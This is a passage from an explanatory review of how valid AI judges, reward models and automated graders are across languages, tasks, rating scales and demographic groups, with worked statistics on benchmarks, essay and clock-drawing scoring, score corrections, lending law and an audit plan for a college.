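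| Safety | 78.0% | 76.4% | −1.6 |
| Staying on topic | 64.2% | 58.8% | −5.4 |
| Several good answers | 57.0% | 64.1% | +7.1 |
| Factuality | 53.4% | 54.5% | +1.1 |
| Mathematics | 51.6% | 56.1% | +4.5 |
| Precise instructions | 36.6% | 38.1% | +1.5 |

The model did much better on safety than on precise instructions, but that doesn't necessarily make its safety scores more valid. As with groups of users, accuracy depends on how far apart the answers are in quality, and it also depends on how many answers there are. Suppose a grader's errors are normally distributed and it picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. If it has to pick the best of four, and the other three are all as good as the worse answer in the pair, it will succeed only about 61% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the labels. If 10% of the labels in one domain are wrong, even a perfect grader will score only about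 90% there.

Comparing two graders on the same questions avoids these problems. The further training made the grader better on questions that have several good answers and worse at judging whether answers stay on topic. The questions were the same before and after, so their difficulty can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. Luo and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.1 points, but the six domains in their table average 56.8% before and 58.0% after, a gain of only 1.2 points.

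*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which measures human preference and correctness separately, though other benchmarks often mix them. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers with the choices of people who used Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all labeled correct or incorrect. A reward model that does well on the second part and badly on the first may be good at finding correct answers but bad at predicting what people like. Frick and colleagues also tested how well PPE results predict the quality of language models trained with each reward model, a check that few benchmarks include.

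The preference pairs cover more than 120 languages, so there are at most about 133 per language on average. If a reward model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy measured on 133 pairs has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Most languages presumably have far fewer pairs, since a few languages dominate most websites. A ranking of the languages by accuracy would therefore mainly reflect noise. The multilevel model suits such data because it pulls the estimates for rare languages towards the average.

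A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Luo and colleagues collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, had ten reward models score them, and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they then picked the ten pairs of answers where the gap between the two answers' scores differed most from one model to the other. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better, and it agreed with the majority of three researchers on 94.5% of a subset of 200 pairs.

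The resulting ranking differed considerably from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did far better on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs, while the winner agreed on 91.6%. But these percentages don't measure a reward model's overall accuracy. The ten rates average 49.9%, as expected if the two models being compared nearly always preferred different answers, so that one was right whenever the other was wrong. The test also uses each model's most unusual judgments, so it shows that a benchmark ranking can fail on hard cases, but not how often such cases arise in practice.

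### What agreement between languages measures

If an AI judge is valid in every language, it should give the same verdict on an answer and its translation. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five judges, five tasks and 25 languages. They showed the judges only reference answers, which were correct by definition, and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect or a grade from 1 to 5. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

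κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of language pairs that get the same verdict, averaged over all the answers. Pₑ is the share that would match if the judge assigned verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output. (The values in their table actually average 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades.) But kappa is a poor measure when nearly all verdicts are the same. Because every answer was correct, a judge's accuracy equals its share of "correct" verdicts, so we can calculate P from the published figures.

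| Judge and task | Accuracy | Kappa | Language pairs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o, questions about a text | 92.0% | 0.37 | 90.8% |
| Aya Expanse, summaries | 89.9% | 0.34 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3, summaries | 59.8% | 0.23 | 63.1% |

GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in 96.1% of language pairs, but chance alone would give 95.4%, so its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is tiny. On summaries, GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, although its verdict changed with the language in about a fifth of pairs. Aya Expanse changed its verdict less often on the same summaries but has a lower kappa.

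In this design, a low kappa means that the judge's errors fell on different answers in different languages, not that its verdicts often differed between languages. If half the answers had been wrong, and GPT-3.5 had judged them as accurately and consistently as the correct ones, its kappa would have been about 0.92. The design also can't distinguish a competent judge from a lenient one, because a judge that called every answer correct would be 100% accurate.

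The results still show large differences between tasks and languages. Llama 3.3 gave different verdicts on summaries in more than a third of language pairs. Judges' verdicts matched their English ones more closely in Spanish and German than in languages with less training data, such as Telugu. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably made verdicts more consistent. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, was among the least consistent judges of mathematics when it graded answers from 1 to 5, with a kappa of 0.03. Fu and Liu suggest that the model is weak at mathematics. If so, a grader's validity in a language also depends on the task.

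### Consistency across languages is not correctness

A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, if it makes the same mistake in each one. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested judges on roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge could not do well by accepting everything. Their method, SEMJ, has the judge translate a question and answer into other languages and evaluate each version separately. If the verdicts differ, the judge is given all the verdicts and its reasons for them, then evaluates the answer again, for up to three rounds.

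On a test of causal reasoning, SEMJ raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 58.6% to 63.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 85.5% to 88.6%. When Fu and Lu allowed more than three rounds with Qwen, its consistency kept rising but its accuracy fell, so it increasingly repeated wrong answers.

Under their threshold, the process stops early only when the verdicts in all the languages agree, so it can't correct an error they all share. Reconsidering also introduced some errors. When about half to three quarters of the language pairs had agreed, the judge changed 18.1% of its verdicts. It corrected 11.9% of verdicts, and since only two verdicts were possible, the other 6.2% must have gone from right to wrong.

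Fu and Lu argue that disagreement between languages contains useful information, because at least one language is often right. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because with two possible verdicts, four random guesses will include the right one 94% of the time. Fu and Lu also compare several languages with repeated runs in one language, but the several languages could include the right verdict more often simply because their verdicts vary more. The gains in accuracy are better evidence.

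The paper's kappas are also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on a test of story endings. If half the answers were correct, and the same answers were used in every language, that accuracy would imply a kappa of at least 0.78, but the paper reports 0.29. That figure may measure whether errors fell on the same questions across languages, rather than whether the verdicts matched.

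### Many judges are checked only in English

The direct way to find out whether a judge is valid in a language is to compare it with people in that language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but not necessarily in every language they used it for. One team, for example, built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such ratings already existed.

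Eight papers reported no comparison of this kind. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali texts and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Another treated a judge's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yorùbá. No paper in the review covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

Some of the studies that did check found differences. One found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the people disagreed with one another, especially in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script. Unless people's disagreements explain this pattern, it is an intercept difference, meaning that GPT-4 overrates texts in those languages. Another study found that judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia, and on answers that required cultural knowledge. A judge that handles a language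 well may therefore still misjudge what its speakers consider a good answer.

### Changing the question or the rating scale

A grader's validity can also change with the question, even within one language. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten language models rate one set of about 500 sentences for sentiment and another for toxicity. The study tried 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on each set, converted all the scores to a 1-to-7 scale, and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people.

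| | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Average size of a judge's bias | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |
| Judges with an average error above 0.5 points | 3% | 83% |
| Average effect of changing the rating scale | 0.06 points | 0.19 points |

People also agreed less with each other about toxicity, but that probably explains little of the gap, because averaging over so many raters gives both sets of human ratings a reliability of about 0.97 or more.

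The effect of the rating scale depended on what the judges were rating. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated zero as neutral, which is correct for sentiment, but a harmless sentence should score −3 for toxicity. A developer who validated this scale only on sentiment would not have seen the problem.

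The best model also changed with the prompt and scale. Across the 12 combinations, five different models came first on sentiment and six on toxicity. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations and ninth in two others.

In a third task, the judges compared 600 answers to very difficult exam questions with the correct answers. They were 96.5% accurate on average but made different kinds of errors. On questions where nearly all judges agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting right ones, though both findings rest on few errors. The average accuracy may also be too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own consensus as the correct verdict for most questions.

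Such differences matter when a judge is used in a domain with a different share of wrong answers. Suppose a lenient judge accepts all right answers and 7% of wrong ones, while a strict judge rejects all wrong answers and 7% of right ones. If half of the answers are right, both judges are 96.5% accurate. If only a tenth are right, the lenient judge's accuracy falls to 93.7% and the strict judge's rises to 99.3%. About 39% of the answers the lenient judge accepts are then wrong.

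### Cases that are hard for judges but not for people

A judge can also be more reliable on one quality of a text than on another. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries by 17 small open language models and eight people. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the people's and the language models' ratings on four criteria, which gave two estimates of each summary's quality. They called a case hard if its ratings were, on average, far from those the Rasch model predicted.

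People's and models' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Knowing which cases people find hard therefore does little to help predict where these models will struggle. Noise must partly explain the weak correlation, because a measure based on three or eight people's ratings can't be very reliable.

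The largest differences were between criteria. For consistency, meaning whether the source article supports the summary, 74.7% of cases counted as hard for the models and 50.8% for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Cong and colleagues set the cutoffs so that half of all cases were hard for each panel. The figures therefore show which criteria were harder within each panel, but not that models are worse than people at judging consistency.

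The judges may also differ in how strictly they define consistency. The Rasch model gives each rater one severity for all four criteria, so if a judge is strict only about consistency, its ratings on that criterion will be far from the predicted ones, even if no particular summary is difficult for it to rate. Adding a term for each combination of rater and criterion, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for raters and target groups, would separate the two explanations.

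### Clock drawings scored by clinicians

In medicine, expert scores provide a stronger standard than ordinary users' preferences. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several language models score 597 drawings from a common screening test for cognitive impairment, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score these drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the sample included about 100 at each level.

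GPT-5 was within one point of the reference score on 92% of drawings, about the same as an image model trained on such drawings (91%). But its scores for the best and worst drawings were often too close to the middle of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. It gave a 5 to 22 drawings with a reference score of 5 and to 26 with a reference score of 4, so a 5 from GPT-5 didn't help distinguish the two.

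Any imperfect grader will score some drawings too close to the middle, because a drawing that deserves a 0 can't get a lower score. GPT-5 did this more often than the image model (34.0% of its scores compared with 25.6%). The difference in slope was small (0.049). Zhang and colleagues regressed the models' scores on the reference scores, the reverse of Cleary's direction, so random error in the reference scores would flatten both lines.

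Showing GPT-5 five examples of each score raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on drawings that deserved a 0. Removing the medical terms from the instructions made it less accurate overall, so caution about medical topics probably isn't the cause of its errors. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on 386 drawings from patients in Thailand, so its errors, at least, carried over from one population to another.

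Zhang and colleagues count a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so the important errors for screening are those between 3 and 4. Changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't affect the result, which suggests that, contrary to their view, errors at the extremes aren't especially harmful for screening. Those errors matter more to a doctor who follows how a patient's drawings change over time. At the cutoff of 3, GPT-5 detected 88% of the impaired drawings and correctly passed 81% of the others. The newer GPT-5.4 detected 97% but passed only 45%.

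Two thirds of the drawings in the benchmark counted as impaired, so about 90% of those that GPT-5 flagged were impaired. In a clinic where 10% of drawings are impaired, the same error rates would make only about 34% of GPT-5's flags correct. A hospital therefore can't take the benchmark's figure as the chance that a flagged patient has a problem.

These results come from one test with one scoring system, and they don't show how well AI judges would grade written medical advice or legal arguments. The review of multilingual judges lists medical and legal judging across languages as future work.

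### What one validation permits elsewhere

Validating a grader in one domain is a reason to try it in another, but not to trust its scores there. There is more reason to trust them if the grader has already worked in several similar domains and its regression lines hardly varied between them. There is less if the new domain differs in language, question, rating scale or share of bad answers, since each of these differences changed some grader's results in the studies above.

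Having people rate a small sample of texts in a new domain can remove much of the uncertainty about how scores relate to ratings there. In the multilevel example, the standard deviation between domains was 0.5 for the intercept and 0.2 for the slope. Suppose scores in the new domain have a standard deviation of 2, and ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.2. If people rate 50 randomly chosen texts, combining those ratings with the results from other domains reduces the uncertainty to about 0.16 for the intercept and 0.08 for the slope. The likely range for the average rating of texts that score 9 narrows from ±1.5 points to about ±0.6.

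Detecting grader bias against a group in the new domain takes hundreds of ratings, as the earlier calculations for two groups showed, so fifty texts are too few. The results from colleges suggest that measuring bias against a group in one setting is no substitute for measuring it in another.

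## Can unequal validity be corrected?

The right correction depends on what is wrong with the grader. If it takes the same amount off every text from one group, a developer can add that amount back. If it stretches or compresses one group's scores, the developer can rescale them. But if the scores are less informative about the quality of one group's texts, adjusting them won't help, and the developer needs a better grader or human review.

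In the earlier example of an AI judge that scores essays from 1 to 10, the reference group's regression line was 1.0 + 0.8X. If the focal group's line is parallel, at 2.0 + 0.8X, the judge undervalues every focal-group essay by 1 rating point. One score point corresponds to 0.8 rating points, so adding 1.25 to the group's scores removes the error. If the focal group's line is flatter, at 3.4 + 0.4X, replacing each focal-group score X with 3 + 0.5X puts both groups on the same line.

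Developers can correct reward models in similar ways. For instance, if a model lowers the reward for a dialect by a fixed amount, they can add that amount back. If the score differences between answers overstate how reliably older users prefer the higher-scoring one, halving the differences for those users can correct the predicted probabilities. But the model would still favour the same answer in every pair, so its accuracy would not improve.

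### Rescaling can't restore lost information

In one version of the flatter-line example, scores and ratings have a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 in the reference group and 0.4 in the focal group. The table shows the effect of two corrections when the pass mark is 7. Teachers rate the good essays 7.8 and the weak ones 3.8.

| | Good essays that pass | Weak essays that pass | All essays that pass |
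|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 69% | 2% | 31% |
| Focal group, uncorrected | 46% | 16% | 31% |
| Focal group, scores replaced by 3 + 0.5X | 26% | 6% | 16% |
| Focal group, distance from 6 doubled | 57% | 24% | 40% |

The first correction makes equal scores predict equal ratings, so the judge would now pass Cleary's test. But it pulls the focal group's scores towards the average, so an essay from that group now needs an original score of 8 to pass, which leaves the group's good writers worse off than before. The second correction gives good essays the same average score in both groups, but it lets more weak essays through.

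Neither formula changes the judge's ranking of the focal group's essays, so each can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To pass 69% of the group's good essays, the judge would have to pass 35% of the group's weak ones.

Averaging several runs would help if the low correlation came from run-to-run noise. Otherwise people have to mark some of the essays, and a lot of them if the correlation is 0.4. If teachers marked every focal-group essay that scored between 5 and 9, the share of good essays that fail would drop from 54% to 16%, but they would be marking 62% of the group's essays.

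### Calibration trials with 12 judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested several corrections on its 12 judges and 977 Brazilian essays, which have marks out of 1,000. It fitted each correction on a sample of human-marked essays, called anchors, and measured the error on 400 other essays. The table gives the average error over the judges and 200 random splits of the essays.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error (points) |
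|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear fit | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the distribution of human marks | 100 | 178 |

The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180, so giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of about 180, which is smaller than the uncorrected judges' error.

The judges' correlation with the human marks averages 0.515. At that correlation, the best possible straight-line prediction has an error of

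180 × √(1 − 0.515²) ≈ 154

More anchors would therefore hardly have improved the linear fit. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the human marks, and the rest comes from information that the judges' scores don't contain. The audit's last method, matching the distribution, would give an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177, at this correlation even with unlimited anchors, although the audit attributes its poor result to overfitting.

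Correcting the offset greatly changed pass-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. An offset fitted on 100 anchors cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of essays. A linear fit gave the same result. The audit concludes that none of the judges it tested should make such decisions alone, even after calibration.

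A single offset also works badly if a judge compresses the scale. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Adding 88 points to every score would remove the average error but leave the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low. (Regression to the mean exaggerates these figures.)

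These trials gave each judge one correction for everyone. Correcting a judge for one group would require anchors from that group. With 100 anchors, the estimated offset would have a standard error of about 16 points. The correction also may not carry over to another exam. From the Brazilian essays to the English ones, the judges' severity relative to human raters changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations.

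### Changing the training data

A developer can also try to prevent unequal validity by training the grader on more texts from the group it grades less accurately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding about 40 dialect prompts nearly eliminated a filter's dialect gap, though the task was probably too easy. Results for student writing are less clear.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT, a small language model, to score short answers, each worth up to 2 points, to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. For every question, they compared four equal-sized training sets: answers by English learners only, answers by other students only, a natural mix with about 15% learners, and an even split. The table shows the median gap between the other students' average score and the learners'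 average, with columns for roughly how many learners' answers were available per question.

| Scored by | 30,000 available | 1,000 available | 200 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Model trained on the natural mix | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Model trained on an even split | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Model trained on learners only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Model trained on other students only | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

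Guo and colleagues conclude that bias against English learners is a concern when a model is trained on about 200 of their answers, but that there is none with about 1,000 or more. At 200, the models trained on the even split and the learner-only set had significantly smaller gaps than the human raters did. The learner-only model's small gap is probably a sign of poor scoring, because it was right on only 54% of answers for the median question, compared with 74% to 76% for the other three models.

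The evidence that 1,000 answers are enough is weak. It comes from only five questions, and with so few, the test that compared the gaps can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, however large the differences. Guo and colleagues also measured accuracy on learners' and non-learners' answers together, so a drop of 10 percentage points for learners alone would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.5 points. With 30,000 answers, though, the models' gaps were so close to the human raters' that a large average bias is unlikely.

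When a group has written too few texts, a developer might have a language model write more. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, tested this at ETS with PERSUADE, a collection of American students' essays. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays with the same mark by students from one ethnic group, then asked the models to guess the group and write new essays in the same style that deserved the same mark. The researchers added the generated essays for every group except white students to a small grader's training data, keeping essays from right guesses separate from those from wrong guesses.

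The table shows the standardized mean difference for each group on 2,000 other essays. A positive value means the grader gave higher scores, on average, than the human raters.

| Training data | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4 essays, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
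| Plus GPT-4 essays, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o essays, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Plus GPT-4o essays, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Badola and colleagues conclude that the added essays can reduce bias, but the essays mostly corrected the grader's tendency to score everyone too high. The difference also fell for white students, although none of the added essays imitated theirs. The gaps between groups, shown in the last column, did not shrink, and with GPT-4o's essays they roughly doubled. Subtracting 0.15 standard deviations from every score would have brought every group's difference to within about 0.02 of zero without any AI-written essays.

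The added essays may have improved agreement with the human marks for some groups. With the essays that GPT-4o guessed wrongly, agreement rose from 0.808 to 0.825 for Black students and from 0.806 to 0.834 for Asian students, but hardly changed for Hispanic students. Some of these gains may be due to chance, because only 98 of the test essays were by Asian students and the researchers also used the 2,000 test essays to choose the best version of each grader.

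Retraining can also use group labels directly. PAFO does this for reward models, and it narrowed but did not close the accuracy gap for users with rare preferences.

### Separate equations for each group

Another option is to leave the grader unchanged and interpret its scores with a separate regression line for each group. If the lines really differ and there is enough data to estimate them, they predict ratings better than a common line. But two people from different groups can then get different predicted ratings for the same score. With the parallel lines, a score of 6 would predict a rating of 5.8 for one student and 6.8 for another.

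That may seem reasonable when it cancels a penalty the grader imposed, but separate lines also improve prediction when the grader is fair. In the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.7, random error alone put the focal group's line 0.3 points lower because the group's average quality was lower. Using separate lines would take 0.3 points off every member's prediction because of how other members write. Someone who cares only about accurate prediction would accept this, but someone who thinks equally good essays deserve equal marks would not.

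Separate equations also require information about each person's group, which few graders have. GPT-4o was unreliable at guessing whether a writer was a native speaker, which suggests that guessing the group from the text would often lead to the wrong equation. If a safety filter were more lenient towards one dialect, people could also imitate that dialect to get past the filter.

In American hiring, such corrections may be illegal. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (Wisconsin Attorney General, 1992). Before the ban, a committee of the National Academies had recommended that score adjustments continue in a system that referred people to jobs using a federal aptitude test. One option was within-group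 percentiles, which compare each applicant only with members of the same group.

Employers may want to adjust scores for social reasons, such as a more diverse workforce, or for technical ones. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline, lists differences in slopes or intercepts between groups as a technical reason. The ban makes no exception for it, so an employer could not use a racial adjustment to correct a test's bias, even after measuring that bias accurately. The ban would presumably cover an AI judge that marks job applicants' answers. It doesn't cover school essays or chatbot rewards, though other discrimination laws may. Its wording also doesn't forbid employers to compare results by group or to replace a biased grader with a better one for everybody.

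### Unequal validity in lending

Lending law raises the question whether unequal validity should count as discrimination in itself. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that regulators have focused on equal outcomes, such as approval rates and interest rates, and neglected how accurately lenders identify good borrowers in each group. Their main measure is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay a loan.

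Suppose a lender approves 500 people from each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, and half of each group would repay a loan. In the first group, the lender chooses well and 450 of the 500 repay. In the second, it chooses at random and 250 repay. The approval rates are equal, but the lender has turned away 250 good borrowers in the second group, compared with 50 in the first. It has also given 250 people in the second group loans they can't repay.

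Caro and colleagues find support for their argument in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which aims to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". They note that in 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main regulator under that law, required the lender Upstart to test its model's predictive accuracy by group. They also cite evidence that credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants, partly because their credit records are noisier. Better data or a better model could improve those predictions without treating applicants with the same score differently.

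However, as with safety classifiers, a gap in this share can come from different base rates even if the score means the same thing in both groups. Lenders also don't observe whether the people they rejected would have repaid. According to *The Arity of Disparity*, a related working paper, reducing unequal validity can make outcomes less equal, and vice versa.

Since Caro and colleagues first made the argument, the regulation that implements the act has changed. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact, the doctrine against neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. Two organisations sued to overturn the changes on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Caro and colleagues had suggested that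 a focus on accuracy might appeal to critics of equalising outcomes, but they also wanted regulators to use disparate impact against unequal validity.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

Some corrections don't require group labels at all. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit how much an AI judge's scores can change when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. The method has three steps:

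1. Make irrelevant edits to a batch of answers and measure the typical change in the judge's scores, Δ (delta).
2. Shrink all the scores towards a central value, keeping only a fraction α of their spread.
3. Add random noise, up to a limit that a formula sets.

The corrected scores M then satisfy

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

D is the original batch and D′ is the same batch with one answer edited. The double bars measure the total change in the scores, τ (tau) is the largest acceptable change, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. To meet the guarantee, α must be small enough that

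αΔ√(2/δ) < τ

If edits typically change the scores by 1 point, τ is 0.5, and δ is 0.01, then α has to be below about 0.035, which would shrink a scale from 1 to 10 to a range of about 0.3 points.

Shrinking the scores enough can meet any target, but it doesn't make a judge fairer. If the judge takes 1 point off essays in a dialect, shrinking cuts that penalty to 0.035 points, but it cuts every 1-point difference in quality by the same amount, so the dialect essays lose as many places in the ranking as before. The noise doesn't remove the penalty either. The formula sets only a maximum for the noise, so the guarantee holds even with almost none.

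Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The corrected rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.61 to 0.99. This shows that the method can preserve information, but if the original ranking was biased, a correlation of 0.99 means most of the bias remains.

The guarantee applies only to the batch tested. It covers only the kinds of edit measured and any unknown bias whose effect is no larger than theirs. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the corrected scores are accurate. A judge certified against changes in formatting could still apply a larger penalty to a dialect. An auditor could include dialect conversion among the edits, but the certificate would then limit only the size of the penalty in points, not its effect on who passes.

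### A worked audit plan

A college might use an AI judge to score essays from 1 to 10 and send students who score below 4 to a support class. It would want to know whether the scores are equally valid for native speakers and for students still learning English.

The criterion is the average of two trained teachers' marks. The teachers mark each essay independently, without seeing the judge's score or the student's language background. To check them for bias, the college also gives them some learners' essays in two versions, one with small grammatical slips corrected. If the marking scheme says such slips don't count, both versions should get the same average mark.

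The college groups students by first language, using enrolment records instead of guessing from the essays. It decides to compare these groups before seeing any results. It also records each essay's topic so that it doesn't mistake a difference between topics for a difference between groups.

**Sample size.** The number of essays needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a slope difference is about

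n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / (b² × v)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the ratings around each group's line, b is the smallest slope difference that matters, and v is the variance of the scores. The college sets b at 0.2, because a slope difference of that size changes the expected rating by 0.4 at a score of 4, which is two points below the average. If s₁ is 1.2, s₂ is 1.8 and v is 4, it needs about 230 essays from each group. To detect a difference of 0.1, it would need about 920. It draws the essays at random within each group, including essays that score below 4.

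The college first predicts the teachers' marks from the judge's scores, as Cleary did, and reports the gap between the groups at a score of 4. With 230 essays per group, the margin of error for that gap is about 0.4 points. The college then predicts the judge's scores from the teachers' marks within each group, correcting for random error in the marks. When two marks are averaged, the variance of that error is a quarter of the variance of the difference between the two marks. The results point to different remedies.

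| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Learners get lower marks at equal scores, but the corrected second regression shows no gap | Random error and different average quality | Average several runs, and don't adjust the scores |
| The judge scores learners lower by a constant amount at equal quality | A penalty | Change the instructions or retrain the judge, then test again |
| The slopes differ in the corrected second regression | The judge stretches or compresses one group's scores | Retrain the judge, or rescale the scores if the law allows |
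| The correlation is lower for learners, although their essays vary as much in quality | Lost information | Use a better judge or human marks |

To address the last fault, teachers could mark every essay that scores between 3 and 5, whoever wrote it. If scores are normally distributed with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, that is about 24% of essays.

The college records the judge's exact version and regularly re-scores a fixed set of essays. In the essay audit, re-scoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. Refitting the offset on 100 anchors also removed the false 133-point decline between two versions of Claude Sonnet, leaving an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

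A change that affects one group more than the other is harder to detect. Given how much individual essays' scores changed in the audit, a sample of 50 essays from each group would let the college reliably detect a difference between the groups' shifts only if it were at least roughly 26 to 58 points. After any version change, the college should therefore re-score all 460 essays and repeat both regressions, which requires no new human marks. It should also have teachers mark a new random sample each year, because new topics and new students can change the regression lines even if the judge stays the same.
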